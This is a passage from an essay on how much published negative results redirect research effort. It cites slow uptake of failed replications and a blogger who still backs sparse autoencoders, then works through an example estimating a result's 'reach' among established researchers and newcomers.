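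The hardest objection to dismiss is that researchers seldom change direction after a negative result. The American Economic Association reports that, among psychology papers published between 2009 and 2017, those that failed to replicate were cited as often as those that held up. Some of those citations may be critical or may predate the failed replication, but they hardly suggest that readers responded quickly. Individual researchers can also stay with an approach after seeing disappointing evidence. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the blogger agarriga says that SAEs were no help at all in his own research, but he calls them the best attempt so far at separating the concepts inside a language model and wants people to keep improving them.

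The estimate can account for low reach with a low value of *r*. If only the failed team moves, the research in the example is worth 8, and a funder should accept that figure unless there is evidence of a wider response. Some reluctance to move is also useful, as the case of the one researcher who stays behind shows.

However, in a field that has grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, newcomers may do much of the future work on an approach, and they have no past investment in it to defend. Suppose people already in the field would do 40 of the next 100 researcher-years and newcomers the other 60. If a published failure redirects 10% of the first group's effort and 70% of the second's, its reach is 46% and the research is worth about 36 units, even though few of the people already working on the approach have changed course.
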